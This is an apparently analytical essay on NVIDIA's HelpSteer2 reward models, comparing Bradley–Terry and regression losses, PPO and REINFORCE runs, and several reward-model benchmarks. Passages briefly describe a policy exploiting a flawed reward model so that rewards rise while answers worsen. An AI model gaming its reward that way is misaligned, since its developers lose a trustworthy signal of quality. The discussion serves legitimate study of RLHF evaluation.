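The dialogue filter needed scores that were comparable across prompts, so a Bradley–Terry model would not have been suitable. Bradley–Terry training constrains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. As Wang and colleagues point out, the rewards can therefore include an arbitrary offset f(x) that varies with the prompt x.

Suppose a Bradley–Terry model gives −12 and −14 to two good answers to a legal question, and −3 and −5 to two bad poems. The model may have ranked both pairs correctly, but a cut-off at −10 would keep the poems and discard the legal answers. A developer can still use the model to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt.

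Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering fine-tuning data, where a developer may want either an absolute cut-off or a ranking. For RLHF they recommend Bradley–Terry models for their accuracy, with regression a close second. The case for Bradley–Terry models rests on a 0.7-point difference on RewardBench before weight extrapolation, so it is much weaker than the argument about cut-offs. They see models that write out a justification as most useful for helping human reviewers, who can read it before deciding.

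### The October 2024 reinforcement learning experiment

In the October experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the policy model on HelpSteer2 prompts and scored its responses with the finished 70B reward model. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifted too far from its starting point.

Both PPO and REINFORCE make a response more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict rewards. For REINFORCE, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt and set each response's baseline to the average reward of the other three. If the four rewards are −3, −4, −5 and −8, the first response has a baseline of −5.67 and is 2.67 above it. The last has a baseline of −4 and is 4 below it.

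Adding 10 to all four rewards would change neither result, so the arbitrary offset f(x) cancels out. PPO's critic, however, has to learn that offset for each prompt, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They hypothesized more generally that a learned critic introduces bias and instability.

The results below use two more benchmarks. Arena Hard has 500 difficult user requests, over half of them about coding, and its score is how often GPT-4 Turbo picks the model's answer over one from an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 simpler requests and compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The answer lengths reported below are from MT-Bench.

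| Model | MT-Bench | Mean length (characters) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (start) | 8.22 | 1,729 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, weighted by preference strength | 8.74 | 1,515 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 1,843 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| PPO with the older Llama 3 70B reward model | 8.71 | 1,506 | 38.2 | 49.3 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 2,200 | 57.6 | 85.0 |
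| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.74 | 1,752 | 57.5 | 79.3 |

NVIDIA released the model trained with REINFORCE as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. It gained 29.3 points on Arena Hard, while the model trained with PPO gained 2.9, which is within the margin of error. Both runs used the same reward model, prompts and starting policy, so a reward model that scores 94.1 on RewardBench can lead to a large improvement or almost none, depending on the training algorithm.

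The REINFORCE and PPO runs differed in more than the algorithm's baseline. REINFORCE generated four times as many responses per training step, and its final run took 64 node-hours of computation, compared with 50 for PPO. Lack of tuning is a less likely explanation for the difference in results, because the researchers found PPO more sensitive to its settings and searched more of them than for the other methods.

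REINFORCE reached higher rewards than PPO and also did better on all three benchmarks, which counts in the reward model's favour. A policy trained hard against a flawed reward model can learn to exploit the flaws, so that its rewards rise while its answers get worse. However, the researchers used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint to keep, so they could have chosen one from before any such decline.

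### How much better the answers really were

REINFORCE made the answers 27% longer on average, and the Arena Hard score wasn't corrected for length. But the length-controlled AlpacaEval score also rose, from 38.1 to 57.6, so length alone can't explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra text is meaningful. The gain could also reflect layout or tone, which a correction for length doesn't remove.

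Scores on tests with fixed answers, reported in the appendices, hardly changed. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 82.2 to 82.4, GSM8K fell from 91.6 to 90.9, and HumanEval rose from 80.5 to 83.5, or about five more of its 164 programming problems solved. Wang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the training did no damage. But because these scores changed so little, most of the Arena Hard gain, from 55.7 to 85.0, probably came from how the chatbot explains and presents its answers. Users may well value better explanations, but a reader who saw only the Arena Hard scores would probably expect a more capable model.

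Wang and colleagues asked several models how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular test at the time. Only the REINFORCE model got it right, by listing the letters one at a time. This is a single prompt, but it shows that a longer answer can be more accurate.

GPT-4 Turbo judged all three chat benchmarks, and the researchers warn that it is generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models it judged. So the REINFORCE model's lead over GPT-4o on Arena Hard is weak evidence that it was the better chatbot. Its improvement over its starting point is more believable because the gap is large and appears on every chat benchmark.

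The second PPO run in the table gives the most direct evidence that the choice of reward model matters. With the older Llama 3 70B reward model, which had scored 88.8 on RewardBench, PPO reached only 49.3 on Arena Hard, below the policy's 55.7 before PPO. With the newer reward model, PPO scored 9.3 points higher on Arena Hard and 5.6 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but only 0.03 higher on MT-Bench. The two reward models differ in base model, labels and loss, so the run can't show which of these caused the gap. A second round of PPO also helped the policy trained with the newer reward model, but not the other policy. Nobody repeated the comparison with REINFORCE, the stronger algorithm, so it's unclear whether the older reward model would have hurt its results as much.

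### The earlier runs with the Llama 3 70B reward model

NVIDIA had already used that older reward model for training in June 2024, with modest results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 70B base model on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations, then tried several ways of using the reward model. In iterative DPO, for example, the model being trained generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a preference pair. TruthfulQA in the table tests whether a model can distinguish true answers from false ones.

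| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2, then iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

PPO left the Arena Hard score almost unchanged. It lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.60 to 0.56, even though the reward model was trained on ratings that largely track correctness. The researchers suspect that the score fell because HelpSteer2 has too few multiple-choice questions to keep the policy from getting worse at them.

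Wang and colleagues emphasise that at least one of their models matched or beat Meta's own chatbot, Llama 3 70B Instruct, on every benchmark. No single model did so on all four. The DPO model did on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, the PPO model on AlpacaEval, and SteerLM 2.0 on MT-Bench.

SteerLM 2.0 uses all five attribute scores. In the original SteerLM, the reward model labels each training response with its scores, and the policy learns to write a response given a prompt and a set of scores. A user can then ask for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 on complexity and verbosity. But that training doesn't check whether new responses earn the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0 adds this check using Bayes' rule, by which the ideal probability of a response, given the prompt and the requested scores, is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the probability that it would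 earn those scores. The reward model predicts a single number per attribute, so the researchers spread each prediction over the possible ratings with a bell-like curve (a Beta distribution). The policy writes ten responses to each prompt. Training then makes a response more likely where its ideal probability exceeds the policy's current one, relative to the other nine, and less likely where it falls short. Two rounds of this training raised the MT-Bench score from SteerLM's 8.17 to 8.28, with no gain on Arena Hard.

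The fine-tuning data mattered more than any of these methods. When the researchers replaced Daring Anteater with Open Assistant, the volunteer-written dataset, the fine-tuned model's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.96 to 6.75. Labelling Open Assistant with the reward model and training with the original SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score to 7.44 and the Arena Hard score from 9.8 to 19.2. Doing the same with Daring Anteater added only 0.21 on MT-Bench and nothing on Arena Hard. The reward model apparently helps most when the data varies in quality.

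### Later uses

NVIDIA kept using the 70B reward model to select data. For the general-purpose part of the training data in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), its family of reasoning models, researchers generated several answers per prompt with DeepSeek-R1 and used the reward model to select among them. A Bradley–Terry model suits this task, provided the selection is between answers to the same prompt. For general prompts, they also used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct to write the answers without visible reasoning, so the reward model influenced that data indirectly.

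The *Reward Models* page in NVIDIA's 2026 documentation for NeMo Curator, its data preparation software, still lists the 340B model for scoring conversations and filtering datasets.

Published accounts of other organisations training chatbots with either model are harder to find. Researchers outside NVIDIA have used the 70B model for evaluation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of similarity among language models' answers to open-ended requests, reports the 70B model's scores alongside those of other reward models and of GPT-4o as a judge.

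## What other benchmarks and training experiments say about the RewardBench ranking

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the runner-up on RewardBench in October 2024, beat NVIDIA's 70B model by 5.7 points on Chat-Hard. To find out why, Wang and colleagues split the category by the source of its labels.

| Chat-Hard subset | Labels from | NVIDIA 70B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | people | 95.0 | 96.0 |
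| LLMBar, neighbor | people | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar, manual | people | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench, hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The Skywork model leads by at most 2.2 points where people labeled the pairs and by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 did. Its lead on Chat-Hard is 26 pairs, 23 of them labeled by GPT-4.

A reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements learns GPT-4's biases as well as its sound judgements, so it has an advantage when GPT-4 also decides which answers a benchmark counts as correct. Skywork's training data included OffsetBias, a dataset with GPT-4 judgements, while HelpSteer2 has only human judgements. LLMBar and MT-Bench tend to favour models trained on GPT-4 data, according to their own creators.

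Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good on Chat-Hard once this bias is taken into account. That's plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the two models also differ in size, base model and the rest of their training data, and the subsets differ in more than their labels. The Skywork model may be better at catching the kinds of mistake in the GPT-4 subsets. People would have to relabel those pairs to settle the question.

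### Correct answers against better-looking wrong ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can tell substance from style. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs, so a reward model can't score well just by recognising the stronger chatbot. The wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word, such as saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of quantum superposition.

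Each response comes in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. That makes nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong response does. Random guessing would score 50% on each type.

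Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, later ran the 70B model on the same test.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The 340B model scored only 56.1 on hard comparisons, but this was the second-highest hard score among the twenty best models in the original study. It was weakest in mathematics (59.8) and code (59.4), compared with 87.5 on safety. It had scored 93.7 on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which covers the same two subjects, so that score is weak evidence that the model can spot a subtle error.

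The 70B model is more accurate than the 340B model when style is neutral or favours the right answer, but does worse than guessing when style favours the wrong one. Its accuracy falls 44 points from easy to hard, compared with 25 for the 340B model. This fits NVIDIA's argument that a separate verbosity score helps a model distinguish length from quality, which RewardBench couldn't test. But the two models differ in base model, labels and loss as well. The scoring is also open to doubt, because Liu, Yao and colleagues say they compared multi-attribute models' scores element by element instead of using the weighted sum that NVIDIA recommends.

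They also plotted the 340B model's correctness scores against its verbosity scores. Right and wrong answers formed separate groups only for safety prompts, and overlapped heavily for mathematics and code.

### Checkable answers and human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One of its two parts tests correctness, using questions from five existing benchmarks whose answers a program can check. A chatbot answers each question 32 times, and the reward model has to score a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same chatbot. The incorrect answers are therefore mistakes a chatbot makes naturally, as it would during reinforcement learning.

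The 340B model was right on 61% of these pairs on average. It scored 70% on general knowledge, 65% on mathematics, 63% on following instructions, 57% on graduate-level science and 49% on code. The code score is about what guessing would achieve, which is unsurprising because HelpSteer2's annotators skipped code. A better score was possible, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM scored 74% on code. Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the 70B model's average at 63.2%, only slightly higher than the 340B model's.

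The other part of PPE has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The 70B model agreed with 64.2% of the votes and the 340B model with 59.3%, slightly fewer than a baseline that always picks the longer answer (59.8%). But when the shorter answer had won, the 340B model agreed with the voters 62.7% of the time, more often than any other model tested. Its overall agreement is low partly because Arena voters often pick longer answers, which get barely higher ratings in HelpSteer2.

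### Nine reward models and nine chatbots

Frick and colleagues also trained chatbots with nine popular reward models, including the 340B model, and asked people which chatbots they preferred. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, all written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The same draw was used for every reward model.

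They then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, each on a different reward model's pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena under uninformative names. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

| Reward model | PPE correctness | Agreement with Arena votes | Trained chatbot's Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 66.6% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
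| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 64.6% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 62.1% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 59.1% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 60.6% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (untrained copy) | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 62.4% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 56.6% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
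| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 61.0% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 59.3% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The chatbot trained on the 340B model's choices came last, though its score was not clearly different from those of three of the others or the untrained copy. The top chatbot scored 44 points higher, which means it would beat the bottom one about 56% of the time. Training on the 340B model's choices seems to have had no visible benefit here.

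Across these reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the chatbots' results, but I would not read this as evidence that a higher RewardBench score makes a reward model worse. With nine data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.67 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Frick and colleagues also chose reward models that scored high on RewardBench, and when scores are close together, noise can easily reverse their order.

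The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covers only one small policy model and one algorithm. DPO may depend on different qualities in a reward model than PPO does. The experiment also didn't include the 70B model, which NVIDIA released after the voting. PPE's scores correlated with the results at 0.77, but the researchers compared many measures on the same nine chatbots, so the highest correlations are probably inflated. Frick and three co-authors had also helped develop the Athene models, which took the top two places. The voting was blind, so their involvement is more of a concern for the design of PPE than for the votes.

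### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues, some of whom had worked on RewardBench, built its successor, RewardBench 2, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users, whereas RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

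The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, and staying on topic. A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct response above three wrong ones. A model that beats each wrong response 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

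In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the 70B model scored 76.7 on this benchmark, the highest of eight older open reward models. An updated version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 75.3. NVIDIA couldn't have tuned its model on it, and the model also came second of the eight on average across seven benchmarks, at 71.6, so its high RewardBench rank was not just a product of tuning. Reward models have improved quickly since then, and Skywork's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, averaged 75.2.

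The same comparison covered 31 open reward models. Their scores on the old and new benchmarks generally rose together, but above about 80 on RewardBench, a higher score no longer reliably meant a higher score elsewhere. Malik and colleagues similarly found that the two versions of RewardBench agreed less about other developers' models than about models the team had trained itself. They see this as a possible sign that developers had been optimising for the first version.

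### Best-of-N sampling and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful reward models are in practice. For best-of-N sampling, they generated 16 answers to each question in seven benchmarks and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. The average score of a model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. This is strong evidence, although the researchers used a fairly weak chatbot to write the answers because stronger ones got too many right for the choice between answers to matter much.

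The RLHF experiments used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, with 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good ones, from the policy's own model family | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 poor ones, from the same family | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
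| 2 from the same family, trained on other prompts | 87.1–88.3 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.6–89.3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models that scored highest on both versions of RewardBench were the best for best-of-16 sampling but among the worst for PPO, where one improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Yet Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. Among the nine good reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference, and the best PPO result came from one that scored only 55.6 on RewardBench 2.

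The case for accuracy benchmarks is based on the poor reward models in the second row. Malik and colleagues trained some models on reversed preference labels, and the worst reward model in the table lowered the policy's score to 38.0. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the top model on the leaderboard.

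In NVIDIA's successful REINFORCE run in October 2024, the reward model and the policy both started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and both used prompts from HelpSteer2, so the run met both of the conditions that mattered in Malik and colleagues' experiment. A developer who uses the 70B model to train an unrelated chatbot may therefore see smaller gains. A mismatch in starting models might also help explain why NVIDIA's older reward model, built on the Llama 3 70B base model, did so badly with the same policy. But only three reward models in the experiment started from a different model than the policy, which was a single small one, so the size of the effect at 70 billion parameters is unknown.

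### Why the size of the score differences matters

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model scores the better response higher. Razin and colleagues (2025) found that it also matters how widely the model spreads its scores over a policy's responses to the same prompt (the reward variance).

The REINFORCE method from the October experiment shows why. Suppose a reward model ranks four responses correctly and gives them rewards of −3.9, −4.0, −4.1 and −4.2. The first response is only 0.2 above its baseline of −4.1, so training barely makes it more likely. If a second reward model gave the same responses −3, −4, −5 and −6, the first response would be 2 above its baseline. Both reward models would have perfect accuracy, but with the same training settings the policy would learn much faster from the second.

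The spread of a reward model's scores depends on which responses the policy writes. The same reward model may separate one policy's responses clearly and give another's nearly equal scores, so a benchmark made from other chatbots' responses can't measure this spread.

### NVIDIA's later reward models

By May 2025 NVIDIA had stopped using RewardBench. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues call it no longer relevant for top reward models, partly because the best ones already score above 95%. They also point out that superficial features of the data can reveal which response was chosen. In mathematics pairs, for example, the chosen response puts its final answer in a box while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can pick the chosen response without checking the calculation.

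HelpSteer3-Preference tests its reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead of RewardBench. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The new reward models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and use the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, but they skip the initial training on helpfulness ratings used for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. One was trained on the English data on general topics, science and code, and the other on the multilingual data.

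NVIDIA also trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with each new reward model and with the 70B model from 2024, using REINFORCE again. The table includes WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | – | – | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| 70B model from 2024 | 70.7 | 48.0 | 66.9 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
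| English, 2025 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual, 2025 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |

The benchmarks that replaced RewardBench didn't predict how the chatbots would rank either. The multilingual model had the best RM-Bench score but produced the weakest chatbot of the three. The 2024 model came last on both reward model benchmarks, yet training with it still raised the chatbot's Arena Hard score by 18.3 points.

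Style may be part of the reason. When the correct answer is short, making the wrong answer long instead of short lowers the English model's accuracy from 84.6% to 59.8%, but the multilingual model's only from 84.7% to 78.3%. If the language models that judge chat benchmarks like long, well-formatted answers, those benchmarks will understate the quality of a reward model that ignores style. The training prompts may be another reason. Each policy was trained on the prompts used for its own reward model, so the multilingual policy got less training on the kind of English requests in these tests.

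Some of the improvement since 2024 came from the newer base model rather than the new data. A reward model trained from Llama 3.3 on the old HelpSteer2 preferences scored 77.3 on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The best of these reached 84.2 on RM-Bench, or 85.5 when it averaged 32 attempts. But they are impractical for most RLHF because a single score takes over 100 times as much computation.

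### Evidence from 2026

Researchers are still trying to make accuracy a better guide to training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors do no harm in reinforcement learning and a few help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, measures that weight errors by their harm usually correlated better with the trained chatbots' performance than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match both best-of-N and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

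*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that have similar scores on RewardBench 2, PPE's human votes and a HelpSteer3 test. Despite those similar scores, they had opposite effects when each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, which kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B. Shared origins may again have played a part, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, so only separate tests of the policy could reveal the failure.
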